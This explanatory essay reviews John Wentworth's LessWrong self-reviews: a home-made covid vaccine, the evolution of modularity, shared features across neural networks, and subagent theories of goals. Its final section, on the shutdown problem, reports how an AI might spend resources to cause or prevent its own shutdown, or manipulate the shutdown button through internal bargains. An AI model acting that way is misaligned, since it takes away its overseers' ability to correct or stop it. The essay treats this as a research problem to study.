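# John Wentworth's self-reviews of his own posts in the LessWrong Annual Reviews

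## The LessWrong Annual Review and the posts Wentworth reviewed

LessWrong is an online forum for essays and discussion about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded it in 2009, according to William Gasarch's *Review of The Engines of Cognition*. In the forum's Annual Review, users revisit posts that are at least a year old and judge which have lasting value. Authors may review their own work, and John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, has done so several times. He works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) and the theory of agency (the study of things that pursue goals).

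Wentworth's self-reviews are short. Most concern theoretical posts whose claims were hard to test at the time, so the reviews mainly record which ideas he still wanted to build on a year or more later.

### How the Annual Review works

Users first nominate posts, and their nominations can be informal. *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth's 2019 post on why living things have separable parts, is an example. One reader praised it for explaining how evolution produces modularity, "contrary to what is often said in this community". Another returned to the post and nominated it because they now saw a connection to AI alignment that made it seem more important. They promised to write up the connection, and a third reader asked to hear more.

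Reviews come next. The standard prompts ask what a post adds to the conversation, how it affected the reviewer's thinking and actions, and whether its claims are accurate. They also ask whether the claims "carve reality at the joints", the forum's idiom for dividing the world where it really divides. Reviewers should also explain how they know. Some check a post's figures one at a time. Others say only that they keep sending the post to friends, which is evidence that it is useful but rather weak evidence that it is true.

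Self-reviews have no fixed format either. One author graded the predictions in their 2021 post about a game-playing AI system and marked one of them wrong. Another made three major changes to their post after 13 months and used the self-review to explain them. Wentworth usually says instead where a post fits in his wider picture of the world and what work it still needs.

People then vote on the posts. In the 2020 and 2021 Reviews, they commonly announced their votes as +1, +4 or +9, and rarely gave a +9. A vote can combine several judgements. One reviewer gave a post +1 for inclusion in a book, because they thought more general material suited the books better, but +9 as the kind of post the site should have more of. Another opposed a post they considered extremely well written because they thought it would spread a bad idea. A high ranking therefore shows that voters wanted to keep a post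 visible, not necessarily that they found its claims correct.

LessWrong published the top 59 posts from 2019, about 187,000 words in total, as a set of books called *The Engines of Cognition*, which Gasarch lists at 720 pages and $30. The theme of the second book is modularity. The 2021 Review included prizes, announced on 10 February 2023, and successful posts from that year carry a "Best of LessWrong 2021" label.

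Each Review is named after the year in which its posts were published, but the reviewing happens about a year after that year ends. LessWrong published the results of the 2019 Review on 1 February 2021 and those of the 2021 Review on 1 February 2023. This is why Wentworth's self-review of *Evolution of Modularity*, written for the 2019 Review, can refer readers to *Science in a High Dimensional World*, an essay he published in January 2021. Depending on the month they were published, posts are between about one and nearly two years old when they are reviewed.

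### Wentworth at the time

When Wentworth wrote the first of these self-reviews, he had been doing grant-funded research for little more than a year. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things, and received his first grant in late 2019. Several of his grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI risk among other things. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, his 2021 guide for people considering the same path, he describes himself as 29 years old, earning about $90,000 that year and setting his own research agenda. He never went to graduate school. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory for ideas about agency, and published most of the results on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

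The guide also explains why someone in his position would write so much about his own strategy. Wentworth calls the field "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers lack both answers and an agreed way of framing the questions. Each researcher has to explain why they chose their problems and tools and what success would look like, often by appealing to intuitions they cannot yet formalize. Wentworth had no journal or department behind him, so much of the public judgement of his work came from comments on his posts, including those from the Annual Review.

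### The self-reviews

This report focuses on four of his self-reviews, from three successive Reviews. Two cover the 2019 posts *Evolution of Modularity* and *Why Subagents?*, the latter of which is about whether a single set of goals is the right way to describe a system that pursues goals. The third covers *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which is about how an AI system could serve wishes that refer to things in a person's own picture of the world. The last covers *Making Vaccine* (February 2021), in which Wentworth describes preparing and inhaling a home-made covid vaccine.

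| Post | Posted | Self-review written | Verdict in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolution of Modularity* | 2019 | January 2021, for the 2019 Review | An early piece of a worldview he now held more strongly; needs a formal, testable model |
| *Why Subagents?* | 2019 | Winter 2020–21, for the 2019 Review | A contribution to the larger question of what kind of mathematical object a goal is |
| *The Pointers Problem* | 2020 | Winter 2021–22, for the 2020 Review | States a confusing problem with mathematical precision, but is not easy to read |
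| *Making Vaccine* | 3 February 2021 | Winter 2022–23, for the 2021 Review | He caught covid in the end; how much the vaccine helped is ambiguous |

Some of his better-known posts are not in the table. *The Plan*, his December 2021 post setting out his research programme, received an enthusiastic +9 from another user. *Selection Theorems*, from the same year, received a long review from a reader who hoped to work on the subject, and other people also reviewed his essays on economics. One more review from that round is easy to mistake for a self-review because it quotes its writer's own unpublished draft, "Economic Agents Who Have No Idea What's Happening", but it is a review of another author's notes on the autobiography of the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie.

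### An outcome he could report: the home-made vaccine

Unlike the other three posts, the vaccine post has nothing to do with AI. It is also the only one for which Wentworth could report a dated event from his own life.

The vaccine design came from RaDVaC, an open-source project for people willing to experiment on themselves. Wentworth and his girlfriend spent about $1,000, including about $850 on peptides, which are short pieces of protein copied from the virus. Each peptide was under 25 amino acids long, compared with 1,273 for the virus's whole spike protein. The immune system is supposed to learn to recognise these pieces. The couple mixed the ingredients at home and inhaled the vaccine as a nasal spray, with repeat doses to follow.

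Finding out whether the vaccine worked was the hard part, because commercial tests look for antibodies in the blood, and an inhaled vaccine can produce immunity in the lining of the nose and airways without producing antibodies in the blood. *Making Vaccine* acknowledges that a negative result would therefore be only weak evidence against the vaccine, though a positive one would mean it had definitely worked. Both of them had tested negative before they began. Wentworth announced that they would test again two weeks after the third weekly dose. If that test was negative, they would add three peptides whose delivery was late, take more doses and test once more. He called the announcement a pre-registration, meaning a public commitment to a plan before the results are in.

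One reader who was also making the vaccine put the chance of "effectively full immunity" at about 75%. Another put it at 1 or 2% and offered an even-money bet on two positive antibody tests. Wentworth declined but said he would bet at 3:1, because he thought antibodies were much more likely in the mucus than in the blood. A commenter with decades in the pharmaceutical industry objected that nobody would ever know whether the vaccine worked without a blinded, placebo-controlled trial. A second industry scientist countered that an individual can learn something useful from an antibody test alone.

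Two years later, one user reviewing the post asked for a postscript on how it had aged. Wentworth's self-review of *Making Vaccine* reads like an answer to that request. He caught covid in May 2022, about 15 months after the home-made doses and about 13 months after a single-shot Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In between, he had stopped worrying about the disease. He ate in restaurants several times a week, took the train to the office every day, travelled, and mostly went without a mask. He wrote that it was "ambiguous how much the vaccine helped", and that this had been the pattern throughout the episode.

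That seems right, and if anything generous to the experiment. Fifteen months without a known infection, while living like that, might suggest some protection, but the conventional vaccine covers nearly the whole period and could account for it. The infection would be unsurprising whether the home-made vaccine had worked and then faded or had never worked. With one person and no comparison group, the experiment can't show which explanation is right, which is roughly what the commenter from the pharmaceutical industry had warned.

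The original post had a second aim, which the self-review does not discuss. Wentworth had graded his own response to the pandemic a D because he saw RaDVaC in his news feed in July 2020 and did nothing about it until December. He made the vaccine partly as practice, so that he would act sooner the next time. He could perhaps have judged the success of this practice better than the immunology. Other reviewers cared more about this aim. One called the post an inspiring example of trying something useful that looks odd, and was unsure whether the medical result even mattered.

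### Terms used in the theoretical posts

The other three self-reviews rest on a few ideas that Wentworth's readers on LessWrong mostly knew already.

A **utility function** assigns a number to every outcome, so that we can describe an agent as choosing whatever has the highest expected number. For example, suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and she values a dry walk with free hands at 10, any walk with the umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives her 8 for certain, so she takes it. If the chance of rain were below 20%, she would leave it at home. She doesn't have to do any arithmetic for this description to hold, as long as her choices fit the numbers.

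The usual reason to expect anyone's choices to fit a utility function is a **coherence theorem**, a result of the form "an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss must act as if it had a utility function". For example, a person might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and be willing to pay ten cents for each swap to a drink she prefers. If she starts with tea, she pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the drink she started with and thirty cents less. No utility function fits her preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than juice, and juice a higher number than tea. The theorems generalise from cases like this, but each needs further assumptions. *Why Subagents?* disputes one common assumption, that the agent can compare any two options.

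An **abstraction**, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. For someone waiting at a bus stop ten streets away, the useful facts about the bus are its position, its speed and perhaps how full it is. The summary leaves out nearly everything else, such as where each passenger is sitting, because those details make no difference at that distance.

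The **natural abstraction hypothesis** adds that the world allows small summaries of this kind, and that many different minds learn roughly the same ones. Children in Norway and Kenya learn the word for "tree" from quite different trees, yet a translator can easily swap one word for the other. The example illustrates the hypothesis better than it supports it, since both children have human brains and learn from adults who already have the word. The hypothesis becomes interesting, and much harder to establish, when the second mind is a machine with neither a human brain nor such teachers.

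## Why evolved and trained systems might have modular structure

A puzzle in biology helped lead Wentworth to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Living things divide into parts at many scales. Proteins have subunits that keep working when a biologist fuses them to other proteins. A bacterium given a different receptor will follow a different chemical. Altering certain genes gives a fly legs where its antennae should be. Yet genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution by copying, mutating and selecting candidate designs, usually produce results that don't divide into clear parts.

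Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (November 2019) takes an explanation from Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. According to Alon, modules evolve when the environment's demands vary in a modular way. An animal that moves to a new habitat may need to eat different food while breathing exactly as before, so it benefits from a digestive system that can change without disturbing the lungs. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, is the counterexample. It does almost the same job in every environment, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function.

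### The simulation behind the claim

The main evidence in the post is a 2005 simulation by Nadav Kashtan and Alon. They evolved a population of logic circuits by letting those that best computed a target function leave more mutated copies. When the target stayed fixed, the evolved circuits were highly non-modular.

Kashtan and Alon then changed the target every 20 generations. They swapped only a piece or two of it each time and kept its sub-tasks, because completely random changes would have given the circuits nothing lasting to adapt to. To see why this might matter, imagine a circuit with four inputs that must report whether the first two differ *and* the last two differ. After 20 generations, the "and" becomes an "or". A circuit with one part for each comparison and a small part that combines the answers needs to change only the small part, while a tangled circuit might need changes throughout.

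Under these "modularly varying goals", the circuits evolved parts that matched the sub-tasks. They also reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed target. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reproduced both effects in a model simple enough to solve mathematically (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

The 2005 work included a second experiment, with tiny neural networks (programs made of simple units joined by adjustable connections). Each network took a grid four pixels wide and two high as input. One goal was to detect patterns on both the left and the right, and the other was to detect a pattern on either side. The reported result was again a modular design, with one module for each side and a small final part that changed with the goal.

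Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with a score called Q. To calculate it, one divides the network into groups and asks how many more connections lie inside the groups than chance would put there:

Q = sum over all groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside a group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to that group's members. A network of six nodes arranged as two triangles, with one connection between the triangles, has seven connections. Each triangle contains three of them and has seven connection ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one group would give a Q of zero. A computer searches for the division with the highest Q, and the researchers compare its Q with that of randomly wired networks, since even random wiring contains some clusters.

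### What Wentworth said about it in January 2021

Wentworth says little about the simulation in his self-review of *Evolution of Modularity*. He calls the post "one seed of a worldview" that he had come to hold much more strongly over the previous year, and connects it to *Science in a High Dimensional World*, *What is Abstraction?*, *Alignment by Default* and his review of the rest of Alon's book. He writes that two ideas unify them. The first is that the universe has a simplifying structure, in that it abstracts well, which implies a particular kind of modularity. The second is that goal-oriented systems tend to evolve a modular structure that reflects the structure of the universe.

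If both ideas are right, different goal-oriented systems should end up with similar modules, reflecting whichever parts of the environment matter to them. Wentworth applies this to organisms, machine learning algorithms and learning in the human brain. He concludes that trained neural networks probably have a modular internal structure that is interpretable, at least to people who know the environment the network developed in. He cites as support the simulations, Alon's case that the insides of biological systems are quite interpretable, and reports that researchers had found considerable modularity and many recognisable features in trained networks.

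He also says the view lacked a more formal and general model that would yield tests. He wanted to check how far different systems learn similar features, and whether the features inside neural networks meet the conditions set by his theory of abstraction. Researchers should also be able to use the model to work out how to look for structures that reflect the environment.

The conclusion about neural networks combines the claims that they have modules, that these modules match the structure of the environment, and that people can understand them. A network might have modules that match nothing in its environment. Or its modules might match the environment closely but be unreadable, because they track patterns for which people have no concepts. The evidence since 2021 is better for some of these claims than for others.

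### Other ways to get modules

An alternative to the varying-goals explanation already existed when Wentworth wrote the post, and a reader raised it in the comments. Building and maintaining connections takes resources, so perhaps evolution favours networks with fewer and shorter connections, and such networks happen to be modular.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, had tested this with the same kind of eight-pixel task. They kept the goal fixed for 25,000 generations. Selection favoured only performance in some trials, and both performance and low connection costs in others. The networks with a connection cost had a median Q of 0.42, against 0.18 for those without. In 56% of the trials with a cost, the inputs from the left and right sides ended up in different modules, which never happened in the trials without one. The modular networks also adapted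 faster when the goal later changed from "and" to "or", taking a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

Wentworth doubted that connection costs were the main cause of modularity in biology, though he thought them plausible for the human brain. He replied that if they mattered so much, organisms should spend a large share of their resources on connections, and most don't seem to. Signalling molecules in bacteria, for instance, take few resources to make. He also thought the mechanism too delicate to explain something as common as modularity, since connection costs would have to balance the benefits of connections.

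The simulation is some evidence against his second point. Clune and colleagues let connection cost influence selection only a quarter of the time, and changing that fraction substantially made little difference to the results. The size of the penalty did matter in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025). Penalizing connections split the networks of simulated agents into separate modules for moving along different axes, but the agents' performance collapsed when the penalty rose past a certain threshold. On his first point, Clune and his co-authors themselves said that costs inside cells needed more study, and that the strongest evidence for connection costs came from blood vessels and nervous systems.

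It doesn't matter very much for the self-review which explanation is right. The modules that evolved under a connection cost still tended to follow the left–right division of the task, and the navigation modules followed the directions of the agents' world, so Wentworth's second idea can hold without varying goals. It does need a qualification, because connection costs also increased modularity on a task with no separable parts, in which a network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the modular task, but some of the clustering evidently came from the pressure to use fewer connections rather than from the structure of the problem.

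The evidence for the varying-goals theory has weakened. Wentworth wrote in 2019 that he had seen no quantitative evidence on how well the theory fits real evolution, although some already existed. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon had reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolisms. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later challenged that link.

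In 2022 Wentworth mentored a small team, mostly new to alignment research, that tried to reproduce the neural-network half of the 2005 simulation. The team hoped to find general conditions under which selection produces modules. Its networks did not become modular under either fixed or switching goals, even when the team changed the mutation rate, population size and selection method.

This failure doesn't settle the question, because the team used a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduced and did not rerun the logic circuits. Clune and his co-authors had also obtained modules by switching goals in their own simulation, at least when the goals switched fast enough. Still, as the team pointed out, an effect meant to explain modularity across all of biology shouldn't disappear when a detail of the selection rule changes.

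The team guessed that repeatedly switching between the same two goals rewards a network finely tuned to that one switch, and such a network need not be modular. Real environments bring changes an organism has never met. A better test would draw on a large set of goals with the same sub-tasks and never repeat one. The team included this test in a list of ten experiments it invited others to run, since only one of its members was writing code for experiments. As of early 2025, LessWrong's *Modularity* page still described the evolution of modularity as having no universally accepted explanation.

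### Modules in trained networks

Developers train today's large neural networks by adjusting all the connections a little at a time to reduce errors, rather than by evolving them, so results from genetic algorithms may not carry over.

When Wentworth wrote the self-review, the evidence on trained networks looked encouraging. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes small image classifiers whose weakest connections were removed near the end of training. These were often more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same number of connections and the same distribution of strengths. But Daniel Filan, who worked on experiments of this kind, later reported that a different measure of modularity showed no more than expected by chance.

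Counting connections may be the wrong way to measure modularity. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, so two parts of a network can look closely linked but exchange no information. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) instead tested what happens when part of a network stops working. They used a standard from neuroscience, by which two tasks rely on separable machinery if damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse.

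The parts in their study can be combinations of neurons' activity as well as groups of neurons. Suppose two neurons are both active during both tasks, but only their sum matters for one task and only their difference matters for the other. Removing either neuron would harm both tasks, while removing the sum would harm only the first. Saha and her co-authors searched for such combinations in networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, and focused on two that share no computational requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

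In one type of network, most neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, and the separation was clear at every level of analysis. In another type, which earlier researchers had considered non-modular, the separation score was 0.00 when the researchers disabled groups of neurons. A computer search for better groups raised it only to 0.08. Allowing rotated combinations, such as the sum and difference above, raised the score to 0.37, and no longer requiring the combinations to be at right angles raised it to 0.47.

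This is fairly good evidence that modules can exist that can't be seen by looking at single neurons. It is weaker evidence that networks are modular in general, since the researchers picked two unrelated tasks and used the task labels to find the combinations. They also reported separations between content and style in vision models, and between grammar and meaning in language models. But there they mainly checked whether similar inputs lay close together, which doesn't show that either function would survive without the other.

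Other recent work produces modules by adding some pressure during training, as Clune and his co-authors did with evolution. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) constrains networks to stay sparse, and compact task-specific parts emerge alongside shared computation. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses a training penalty inspired by random noise. So several kinds of pressure lead to modular networks, but it is less clear whether ordinary training supplies enough of that pressure by itself.

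### Whether different networks learn the same features

Researchers have since run large-scale versions of one of the tests Wentworth asked for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) surveys findings that networks with different random starting points, sizes and designs develop similar internal representations, sometimes even when one handles images and the other text. It also raises a possibility close to Wentworth's second idea: if the structure inside networks mostly reflects the structure of their data, then studying networks may amount to studying the data and whatever generated it.

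Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They measured how similar each of 162 vision models' internal responses were for every pair of 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. They then extracted 50 dimensions per model from these similarities. One dimension might give high values to animals, and another to red things. They matched each dimension with its counterpart in every other model and scored the agreement, where 0 meant no more than chance and 1 meant that the same dimension appeared in every model.

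The scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs on a single model agree at only about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached about two thirds of the practical maximum. Untrained networks scored near the bottom, which suggests that the agreement comes from learning. The type of network, its size and its accuracy did not explain which models had more shared dimensions. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76).

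This partly supports Wentworth. He concluded that systems would come to share structures reflecting the *relevant* parts of their environment. Consistent with this, models trained for a narrow purpose shared less. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056 on average, while otherwise identical networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. But Mahner and colleagues say the convergence is far from complete. They also note that their models were mostly trained on tasks that people find useful. Such a selection could make human categories look more universal than they are.

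Language models provide a test with less overlap in the training material. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that different groups trained independently, each on a single language. Their internal representations of sentences with the same meaning could still be aligned, and the alignment improved with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. The models resemble the children in Norway and Kenya who learn the word for "tree" from different trees. This test also has the same weakness, because people wrote all the text. The models may have picked up shared concepts from the writers, so the result doesn't show that any kind of mind would tend to learn those concepts from the world.

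Neither result says much about modules. Two networks could represent "animal" in the same way and be equally tangled inside.

### How much of it people can read

Mahner and his co-authors also asked people to label about a thousand of the dimensions from the photographs that scored highest on each. Raters found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Most of the other highly shared dimensions captured object concepts such as animals or food. This supports Wentworth's view because it links the features that different systems share to the features that people can understand.

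The other dimensions also matter, however. A dimension's score for being shared was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the model's overall pattern of similarities, so someone who looked at only the shared, understandable dimensions would miss much of what shapes the model's representations. The self-review's claim that trained networks are likely to have human-interpretable structure holds up if it means that they contain some, but looks too optimistic if it means that people can expect to understand most of what is there.

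The tools for reading networks can also find different features in the same model. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model and the same data, with only the random starting point changed. In one case, with a list of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs. A mismatch between the lists for two models is therefore poor evidence that the models themselves differ.

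The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the useful information, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports. The unstable features matter little individually, and they often reflect a small region of the model's activity that recurs across runs but is divided into different features each time. In those regions, there may be no single correct list of features for a person to read.

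## Whether an agent's goals must form a single utility function

Finding the goals inside a trained network, as well as its concepts, first requires knowing what kind of thing a goal is. Alignment researchers usually answer that it is a utility function, and they usually cite coherence theorems as support. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth accepted much of the reasoning behind those theorems but denied that it leads to a single utility function. Four years later, he changed his mind about much of this.

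### The argument for a committee

The simplest coherence argument is that an agent whose preferences run in a circle, like the tea drinker who kept paying to swap, wastes money. If evolution or a market selects against such waste, the systems that survive should have preferences without cycles. Wentworth agreed with this but objected to the next step, from preferences without cycles to a utility function. That step works only if the system can compare every pair of options, an assumption decision theorists call completeness.

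Wentworth's example of incomplete preferences is an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. One could still give each pizza a number consistent with all the agent's preferences, but more than one numbering would work, and each would imply a ranking of pepperoni and mushroom that those preferences don't include. Wentworth thought that some systems have no such hidden ranking and do prefer to stay in their current state.

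He then pointed out that any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options match the decisions of a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and the power to veto changes that make it worse off. Matching the pizza agent's preferences takes two subagents.

Suppose one committee member cares only about getting more pepperoni and the other only about getting more mushrooms. For each topping, the menu has a light pizza with one handful and a heavy pizza with three. The committee will swap a light pizza for a heavy one with the same topping. It refuses every swap from one topping to the other, even light pepperoni for heavy mushroom, because the pepperoni member would lose a handful.

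No utility function fits these choices. If refusing a swap means the current pizza is at least as good, light pepperoni must score at least as high as heavy mushroom, which beats light mushroom. Light mushroom must score at least as high as heavy pepperoni, which beats light pepperoni, so light pepperoni would have to score higher than itself.

Yet nobody can drain money from the committee. It accepts a swap only if one member gets more and the other loses nothing, so it can never return to a pizza it has given up. If a trader offers to swap light pepperoni for light mushroom for a cent, and to swap back for another cent, the committee refuses both offers.

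### Markets, and some early objections

Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Markets are the standard case of a system that outsiders can't easily exploit, but economists have long known that a market needn't behave like a single investor with a utility function. Its behavior depends on who holds the wealth. If events leave cautious investors with most of the money, the market as a whole may hold more bonds than if bold investors had done well, even at the same prices. The market will never move from one distribution of wealth to the other by itself, because the investors who would lose won't agree to it.

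Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, wrote up the disagreement over this example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). The character who speaks for Wentworth argues that "you can't pump money out" establishes only a weak kind of efficiency, and that markets lack the stronger kind. His opponent answers that markets don't contradict the original claim, which was that a sufficiently good optimizer will be efficient, not that every efficient system is an optimizer.

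One reader of the 2019 post asked what the pizza agent does when it has no pizza yet and must choose between pepperoni and mushroom. If it picks one and then refuses to swap, its decision depends on how someone frames the offer. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't settle this choice, which depends on the system's internal structure. For instance, a market that sells five shares could take them from many different combinations of owners.

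Another reader worried that the argument proves too little about minds, because people who say that a mind contains subagents usually mean that it has such parts, not merely that its preferences have gaps. Wentworth conceded the difference, but conjectured that evolution would rarely produce the behaviour without the parts. He reasoned that a system built from subagents would still avoid wasting resources after most changes, while one that only happens to behave like a committee could start wasting them after a single mutation. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

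### The self-review

Wentworth wrote his self-review of *Why Subagents?* for the 2019 Review, in the winter of 2020–21. It opens with "the type signature of goals", which he calls the overarching topic of the post, and contains little about pizza or markets. In programming, a type signature specifies the kind of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns.

He thought the question mattered because people who want to align an AI with human values, or build tools for interpreting neural networks, need to know what kind of thing they are looking for. Otherwise, he wrote, the analysis risks being as confused as trying to subtract 3 from "cookie". An interpretability researcher who searches a network for one utility function could miss its goals entirely if they take the form of several competing utility functions.

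Traditionally, a goal takes in a state of the world and returns a number. Wentworth thought this view was confused about both the input and the output. He still endorsed the post's correction to the output, that it should be a set of numbers, one for each subagent. He thought the input was a harder problem. His best answer was that human values take in variables from a person's own model of the world, the subject of *The Pointers Problem*.

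Wentworth listed two gaps. The post dealt only with outcomes that are certain, and he wanted a proper coherence theorem for the case he cared about, which involves probabilities. He also wanted to know whether trained neural networks or bacteria contain subagents. He expected such evidence to be the real test, but thought the theory had to come first, because researchers could use a theorem to work out how to look for subagents.

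The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already developed part of the theory for probabilities in their work on expected utility without completeness, as a reader later noted under the post. They showed that if preferences over gambles satisfy the other standard axioms, they match a council of utility functions, in which one gamble beats another only if every member agrees. But they assumed those axioms, while Wentworth wanted to derive the council from the fact that a system doesn't waste resources.

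### How the committee can do better

The problem with the committee turned out to involve probabilities. In June 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that a committee's members can gain by making agreements in advance, and that these agreements fill the gaps in the committee's preferences.

Suppose the same two members, with the same menu, face one of two equally likely evenings and don't know which. On one, they will have a light pepperoni pizza and someone will offer them a heavy mushroom one. On the other, they will have a light mushroom pizza and someone will offer them a heavy pepperoni one. They can expect the following numbers of handfuls.

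| Plan | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept only heavy mushroom | 0 | 2 |
| Accept only heavy pepperoni | 2 | 0 |
| Accept both offers | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A committee whose members each have a veto refuses both offers. If the members agree beforehand to accept both, each expects three times as much, and they don't have to decide how pepperoni compares with mushroom. The agreement replaces a 50/50 chance between the two light pizzas with a 50/50 chance between the two heavy ones, which the committee prefers.

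But a committee that keeps this agreement has a utility function, namely the total number of handfuls. It is now indifferent between light pepperoni and light mushroom, and it prefers a heavy pizza of either kind to a light one.

The odds needn't be even. Suppose there is a 90% chance of the evening with light pepperoni. The pepperoni member would then reject a deal to always accept both offers, since it would usually be the one giving something up. The two could still agree to accept heavy pepperoni whenever it is offered and heavy mushroom a quarter of the time. The pepperoni member would expect 0.975 handfuls instead of 0.9, and the mushroom member 0.675 instead of 0.1. Their choices would then fit a utility function in which a handful of mushrooms counts a third as much as a handful of pepperoni.

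All of this requires a binding agreement. Once the evening arrives and the light pepperoni pizza is on the table, the pepperoni member would do better to break the agreement. If the members had known which evening was coming, one of them would have refused to sign unless the other could compensate it otherwise. The 2019 post had set uncertainty aside as "a wide-open problem", so it did not consider the situation in which the bargain benefits both members.

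Wentworth therefore no longer accepts the main takeaway of the 2019 post, that a committee with vetoes can replace a utility function almost anywhere. He now expects a capable system to notice what it loses through the vetoes and bargain them away. This also undermines the half of the type signature that his self-review had treated as more or less answered. The mathematics of the committee still holds, and so does the description of real markets, since their investors can't write a contract for every contingency. Something similar may be true of people, who often fail to stick to compromises between their competing wants.

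### Thornley's and Petersen's replies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had attacked coherence arguments a few months earlier, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems people usually cite and found none showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or else pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes completeness and isn't about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it also assumes completeness. Wentworth partly agrees with Thornley. In a review of an essay by Yudkowsky, he called it debatable whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern result is a coherence theorem.

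Thornley also explained that slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

Thornley understands a gap to mean that the agent picks arbitrarily when it has no preference, whereas Wentworth's committee keeps what it has. An agent that picks arbitrarily can end up worse off. It might turn down heavy pepperoni for a later choice between light mushroom and light pepperoni, then take the light pepperoni, and so get one handful when it could have had three. Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. He argued that an agent can always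 follow this policy without acting against any of its preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, objected that the agent has no reason to follow the policy at the second choice, because the heavy pepperoni is gone and nothing still on offer is better than the light pepperoni. This objection is reasonable if the question is what rationality demands. But Thornley was asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a training process that punishes waste could produce a system that remembers what it turned down, whether or not it has a reason to.

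Sami Petersen challenged Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, an agent discards any available plan that another beats, then picks any remaining plan that was not beaten by one available at an earlier stage. He proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. In the pizza example, it would discard the first plan in the table because accepting both offers beats it. None of the other three plans beats another, so the agent avoids the waste and still has gaps in its preferences. Petersen thought Wentworth and Lorell were wrong to consider only agents that stick with a default unless something clearly better comes along.

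Wentworth replied in the comments a couple of months later, arguing that once the agent has picked a plan, it will behave as though its preferences were complete. The example supports this, since some utility function would recommend each of the three surviving plans: one that counts only mushrooms, one that counts only pepperoni, or one that counts both. Petersen responded that what matters is which plans the agent was willing to pick at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, even though it had no preference for hay over water.

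### What depends on the dispute

Thornley and Petersen care about these gaps because of the shutdown problem, the problem of building a useful AI that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. If the AI can compare every pair of futures, it will nearly always at least slightly prefer either a future in which someone presses the shutdown button or one in which nobody does, and it may use resources to bring about the one it prefers. An AI with a gap between the two might not try to influence whether anyone presses the button. Thornley was still developing this proposal in 2025.

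Wentworth worried that Petersen's agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop its operators from changing that. He also thought its subagents could make the kind of bargain that the pizza committee makes. One subagent might favour futures with the button pressed and another favour the rest. They could agree to cause a shutdown when the first would gain a lot from it and prevent one when the second would gain a lot from that, so the system would manipulate the button in both directions.

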